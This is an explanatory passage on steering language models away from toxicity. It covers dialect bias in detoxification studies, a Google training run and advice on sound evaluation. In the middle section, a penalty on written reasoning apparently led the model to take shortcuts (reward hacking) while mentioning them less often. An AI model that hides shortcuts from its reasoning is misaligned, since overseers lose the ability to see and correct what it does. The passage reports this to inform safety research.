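A filter that rejected 99% of all texts about women would increase the loss on 100-token texts by at most 0.046. For comparison, the strictest filtering of the training data increased it by about 0.17 even on the least toxic documents.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested steering on a medium-sized GPT-2. PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect they compared with African-American English, but 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, stronger steering did more damage. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high under strong steering.

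The researchers also asked people to compare steered continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity but made the text less fluent or less relevant to the topic, especially after prompts in African-American English. People preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones. For example, given the African-American English version of a tweet about confronting a rude man, GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

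Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the classifiers' training data. People who label comments often don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also name the minorities they attack, so a classifier may learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. Some of the loss in quality comes instead from training the classifiers on website comments and running the tests on tweets.

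Both studies are from 2021, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for current models. Newer classifiers handle context better, but they can still confuse hostility with text about hostility, as GPT-4 did in Gligorić and colleagues' test. That test didn't measure how current steering affects a minority dialect, and finding out would take a new comparison like those in the 2021 studies.

### A penalty during training

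Selecting against a score can also backfire in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good grade without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any commercial model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the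 penalty caused the drop.

The 61% figure overstates even the drop in openness. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of only 28%. Anyone who only counted the terms would also have missed that the model probably took more shortcuts.

Training with a penalty differs from steering during decoding because it changes the model itself. A classifier used in decoding only chooses among texts the model could already write. It leaves the model unchanged, so the original behaviour returns if the developer switches the classifier off. Training can make a model often do something it rarely did before, such as taking a shortcut without mentioning it, and the change remains after the penalty ends. Google's figures therefore can't be used to predict how often a steered model would hide a behaviour, but in both cases trying to suppress a sign of a behaviour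 can reduce the sign more than the behaviour itself.

### What a sound test needs

Testing whether steering has removed a behaviour requires a judge independent of the steering classifier. Korbak and colleagues, for example, used the same scorer to label their training data and grade their models. A second classifier is better, but it can share the first one's errors. Welbl and colleagues used two, both trained on people's ratings of online comments. *FastGuide* (2026), which speeds up steering by a reward model, reports a second quality score to guard against over-optimising the first. If the second score falls while the first keeps rising, the steering is probably too strong.

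People need to rate some of the text too. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues added human comparisons because toxicity classifiers partly rely on misleading cues. The choice of texts matters as much as the number of raters. Welbl and colleagues included more high-scoring texts, which is a good way to find false alarms, and corrected for this in their averages. To find missed insults, raters must see many low-scoring texts. If they find no insults in 300 randomly chosen texts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

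A random sample may contain few prompts that invite a polite insult, so researchers should also search for paraphrases. They can use prompts that call for the behaviour in other words, as Hartvigsen and colleagues did, and look for continuations that people find insulting but the classifier scores as harmless. They should repeat this at several steering strengths, because a setting that works with five draws may fail with 64. They should also run the same prompts without steering as a baseline.

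Finally, the test has to measure what the steering removes besides the behaviour, by counting the harmless texts the program rejects and having people judge the quality of the rest separately for different subjects and dialects. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in the corpus that Welbl and colleagues used, so a model could lose the dialect entirely and its overall average score would hardly change.
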